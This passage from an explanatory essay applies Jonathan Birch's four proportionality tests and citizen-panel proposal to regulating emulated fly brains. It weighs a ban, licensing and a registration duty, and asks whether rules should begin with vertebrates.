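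Birch is a little less settled in his book than in the interview. He calls a moratorium probably the safest way to remove the risk and says it deserves discussion. In the last pages, he describes a tiny fly that landed on his finger and stayed there throughout a twenty-minute walk. He expects people to build something as complex as the fly one day, fears that they will merely use it, and wonders whether the only sure way to avoid this is never to try.

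### Four tests of a proportionate rule

Birch would leave the choice to a panel of about 150 citizens picked at random. Experts would explain the risks, and the citizens would apply four tests to each proposal, setting aside any that failed.

1. **Permissible in principle.** The measure must respect absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, and must not offend the public's basic values. Governments may limit other rights for a good enough reason.
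2. **Adequate.** It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If nothing can, it must do as well as any permissible measure would.
3. **Reasonably necessary.** It must not impose costs beyond those needed for adequacy.
4. **Consistent.** It must fit with how people treat comparable risks, or there must be a good reason for the difference. It must also not create a serious new risk of its own.

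Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that 150 people cannot all debate properly, that whoever writes the list of options controls much of the result, and that such a panel will favour humans. Birch responds to the second objection by proposing to publish the list in advance and let outsiders force additions to it. He answers the third less fully, saying that the panel may choose to add members who speak for others. The tests are useful even without a panel, because the head of a laboratory or a start-up can ask whether a decision would survive a panel's scrutiny.

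The verdicts below cover a ban on emulating fly brains, a licence that requires independent review, and a light duty to register the work and publish any markers of sentience. They are a guess at what a careful panel would conclude.

| Measure | Permissible in principle | Adequate | Reasonably necessary | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, present models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban, accurate fly | Yes | Yes, if countries cooperate | Only if a licence would not do enough | No, while live flies lack protection |
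| Licence, present models | Yes | Yes | Only if future risks count | Doubtful |
| Licence, accurate fly | Yes | Yes, if it covers everyone | Yes | Yes, if live-fly research faces similar review |
| Register and publish, present models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register and publish, accurate fly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A ban would limit scientists' freedom, but Birch holds that restricting research does not violate anyone's right to life merely because it delays medical advances. A ban is therefore permissible in principle. It is not necessary for present models, because the risk is already so low that milder measures are enough. Birch's example of a measured response is the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, rather than on all pesticides. The equivalent here would be to restrict particular experiments, such as prolonged simulated injury,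 and allow the rest of fly modelling to continue.

The greater problem with a ban is that it would be inconsistent, and a more accurate emulation would not fix this. As long as experiments on live flies remain unregulated, banning emulations would push researchers back to the animals, which are more likely to feel the harm the ban was meant to prevent. A panel could still choose a ban if it decided that no risk of mass suffering in accurate emulations was acceptable, but it would then have to explain why it accepts that risk for real flies.

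Licensing works well for accurate fly emulations. Reviewers could ask how many copies a project needs, how long each must run, and whether the project could get the same result without a punishment signal. The licensing requirement has to cover universities and hobbyists as well as companies, or the work will move to whoever is exempt.

For present models, the answer depends on a tension in Birch's framework. Under his necessity test, precautions must not impose greater burdens than the risk requires, but his run-ahead principle calls for precautions that go further. The two agree only if the panel counts credible future models among the risks it is trying to reduce. On that reading, a government could justify drafting a licence now, but requiring a doctoral student to apply for one to run Shiu's feeding circuit would be harder to defend.

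Birch's suggestion for human brain tissue would resolve much of the inconsistency. He wants a single review board to consider research on this tissue alongside animal research, and to ask both whether the tissue could replace more animals and whether the work on it is going too far. A board that reviewed research on both live and simulated flies could ask the same questions, but it would first need authority over live flies, which British and European law does not give it.

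A duty to register and publish would require very little of the teams at work now. Asis and Minnick's team have already published what their simulated flies learned, and Eon has described how its fly works. Governments would also learn how many fly models are running, where, and for how long, which they can't easily find out at present. Laboratories that keep live flies face no such duty, but the difference is small and there is a reason for it: biologists already know what a living fly can do.

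The disclosure duty would be inadequate for an accurate emulation, since a company could register a million suffering flies without breaking any rule. Even before emulations are accurate, if a developer must publish every marker that appears, the easiest way to comply is not to look for any. The rule would therefore have to require every developer to run a few specified tests, such as checking whether simulated damage activates the network's own dopamine neurons.

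### Why stop at the backbone?

The strongest argument for drawing the line at vertebrates is consistency. Many countries already require a licence for painful experiments on mice and fish, so the same rule for emulations would not restrict experiments on a copy more tightly than experiments on the original animal. Boards that oversee animal research also have decades of experience with pain in mice but none with pain in flies. Finally, the evidence for sentience is stronger in vertebrates, since even the New York Declaration expresses much more confidence about mammals and birds than about insects.

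The difference in evidence for sentience between mice and flies is smaller for emulations than for the animals themselves. Suppose a mouse is certainly sentient, a fly has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, and there is a 30 per cent chance that copying the neurons is enough for sentience. An accurate mouse emulation then has a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, and an accurate fly emulation has a 6 per cent chance. Both figures are uncertain mainly because nobody knows whether software can feel anything, and whether the original animal had a backbone has no bearing on that. A mouse brain also has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, so the hardware for one emulated mouse could run several hundred emulated flies.

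The first vertebrate to be emulated may be a larval zebrafish rather than a mouse. Wang and colleagues estimate that its brain has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than an adult fly has. Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult flies as sentience candidates, but lists the larval stages as still needing study. A rule that began with vertebrates would therefore cover an emulated larval zebrafish but not an emulated adult fly, which has a larger brain and, on Birch's account, a stronger claim to sentience.
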